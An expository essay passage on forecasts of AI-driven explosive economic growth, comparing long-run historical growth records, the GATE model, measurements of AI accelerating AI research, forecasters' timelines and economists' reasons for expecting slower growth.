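The long-run record best supports the claim that growth can change regime. No plausible error in the early population figures would remove the rise in growth after 1500. Davidson uses this history to answer the objection that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything observed. Annual growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% around 1900 also exceeded all earlier rates, so the same objection would have wrongly ruled them out. Of these two figures, only the one for 1400 is shaky.

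The objection has been wrong before, but that does not prove it will be wrong again. Still, as Davidson notes, anyone who rules out a further rise in growth has to explain why growth jumped before but cannot jump again. One possible explanation is that growth jumped when most of the economy stopped depending on land, a limit it cannot escape twice. But AI would remove a different limit, the number of people available to work.

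The record is of very little use for predicting when growth will accelerate. Estimates based on counting past jumps put the chance of another by 2100 anywhere from negligible to more than one in four, and Roodman's main estimates of the explosion date range from 2041 to 2073. Christiano hypothesizes that the wait for a significant acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the economy's current doubling time. With a doubling time of about 23 years, a wait of two to five doublings would end between the 2070s and the 2140s. Christiano would also put the chance of stagnation above its historical average, because growth has been slowing for decades.

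The speed of a new regime is almost as uncertain. In Roodman's series, output doubled about every 198,000 years before 10,000 BCE and every 1,780 years from then until 1 CE, a speed-up of about 110-fold. It doubled every 560 years from 1 CE to 1820, and the latest doubling took 19 years, a speed-up of about 30-fold. If growth sped up 110-fold from today's rate, output would double in about nine weeks. With a 30-fold speed-up, it would double in about eight months. Hanson's method gives a doubling time of about two weeks. All three imply growth far faster than 30% a year.

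Ratios like these leave out anything that might slow a future economy. Davidson lists possible obstacles, including regulation, the extraction of materials and experiments that take a fixed amount of time. There are also examples of fast growth. China's economy grew by 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions. Bacteria show that a complex system can grow very fast, but their growth doesn't depend on building infrastructure such as power stations. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some obstacle would keep growth below 30% a year, but admitted having spent very little time on the question.

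The record gives conflicting precedents for how suddenly growth can speed up. In Hanson's preferred fit, the change to farming is abrupt and the change to industry is very gradual, measured in doublings. The archaeological evidence casts doubt on whether farming produced a single worldwide jump. Christiano thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely even if an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, because that part would still depend on slower ones. His argument is about how an AI economy would work and doesn't depend on figures from before 1900.

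### Growth models that start from AI

Some forecasters begin with the technology. *Growth and AI Transition Endogenous*, or GATE, is a model by the research group Epoch AI, and *GATE* (2025) describes it in three parts:

- **AI development.** Investment in chips, data centres and research produces effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
- **Automation.** More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do now, and do more work on each.
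- **The wider economy.** Automation raises output, and society reinvests part of the extra output in AI.

These parts form a loop similar to the one between people and ideas, but it doesn't require an estimate of ancient population. Users of the model set quantities such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding production quickly and the amount of compute needed for full automation. People can hope to measure many of these within a few years.

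According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent rate of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that such surges occur more easily in the model than they expected, and they argue for moderate optimism.

The results depend on the assumption that any task can eventually be automated with enough compute and innovation. GATE's other simplifications affect its estimates in different directions. It omits productivity growth unrelated to AI, which lowers them. Its basic version also has a single planner who foresees the benefits of AI perfectly and invests accordingly, while real investors are uncertain and cannot capture all the benefits of their research. Optional modules can account for these differences. Epoch AI cautions that the model's output is not the group's forecast.

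*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) looks only as far as 2030. Charles Jones, whose equation describes how ideas get harder to find, co-wrote it. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year, half the threshold for explosive growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues do not claim that the extreme scenario is likely.

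Newer data have also weakened one objection that Davidson found partly convincing in 2021, that no part of the economy was growing explosively. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year. The cost of a given amount of AI work therefore fell by almost 90% a year. But one sector can grow this fast without much effect on total output if the rest of the economy makes little use of what it produces.

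### Measurements of AI progress

Other forecasters extrapolate the progress of AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and is 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included.

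Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that the use of AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They now think that during 2027 a company will probably become better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

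They reached the 2027 date by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and extending the productivity gains that researchers report gives mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes their August forecast, which relied on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, how much it helped engineers, and company revenue. None of these inputs is more than a few years old.

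Recent data can also mislead. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's fastest model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by that month. Recent measurements are far better than any estimate of population in 1 CE, but they cover a short period, and the most influential ones come from a single company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The calculation assumes that the acceleration compounds, and von Foerster's curve likewise extended an acceleration that was real at the time but did not last.

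Ege Erdil, who found the case for AI-driven growth persuasive in 2023, expects a longer wait for advanced AI than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project does. In their podcast debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

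Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software, without more chips or much new data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo expects that once AI research is fully automated, progress will probably speed up a lot and overcome present weaknesses such as the need for so much data. A later model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues use, predicts superintelligence in about a year if this acceleration occurs. Whether it occurs depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find in AI research. Economists have the same uncertainty about φ in Jones's equation, but AI researchers can study the question with experiments on current systems.

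Christiano's views show how little the old record now matters to these forecasts. In November 2026 he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). No discovery about ancient economies since 2020 could account for the difference between that estimate and "maybe, maybe not". Patel also moved from expecting superintelligence in about a decade to expecting it by 2030, because of recent AI progress (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

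### Why economists expect less growth

Economists can expect rapid progress in AI's abilities without expecting equally rapid growth in output. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline and expect AI to affect output only after "long and variable lags". They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast is compatible with explosive growth later in the century.

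Current data are consistent with a lag. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total American productivity has been small so far. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so they could not capture any effect of systems released since.

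Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise American GDP by less than 2% in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but reached a very different conclusion because they chose different inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

Such a calculation essentially multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost saving on that work. If AI affects 5% of the work and cuts its cost by 15%, productivity rises by about 0.75% in total. If it affects half the work and cuts the cost by 40%, the total gain is about 20%. The method suits a technology whose uses are already fairly clear. It leaves out the loop in GATE, in which higher output funds more automation, so it cannot produce accelerating growth, whatever the inputs.

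Forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade therefore range from 0.1% to 30%, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). Part of the spread arises because some forecasts are for world output and others are for American GDP or productivity. Shenk traces the rest to three assumptions that imply different things about the present, so researchers can already test them.

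Tasks also depend on one another, which is a further reason for caution. Davidson discusses a model by Aghion and colleagues in which essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back the whole economy. Suppose production needs every task in fixed proportions, AI does half of them at almost no cost, and the displaced workers all move to the other half. Output can then at most double. A doubling spread over 15 years adds about 4.7% a year, close to Moll and Imas's baseline for total growth.

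If people are needed for only a tenth of the work, output can rise tenfold. Spread over ten years, that rise would mean growth of about 26% a year from AI. Growth would then slow unless AI took over the remaining tasks too. Davidson points out that firms might also reorganise their work to avoid the tasks that AI cannot do.
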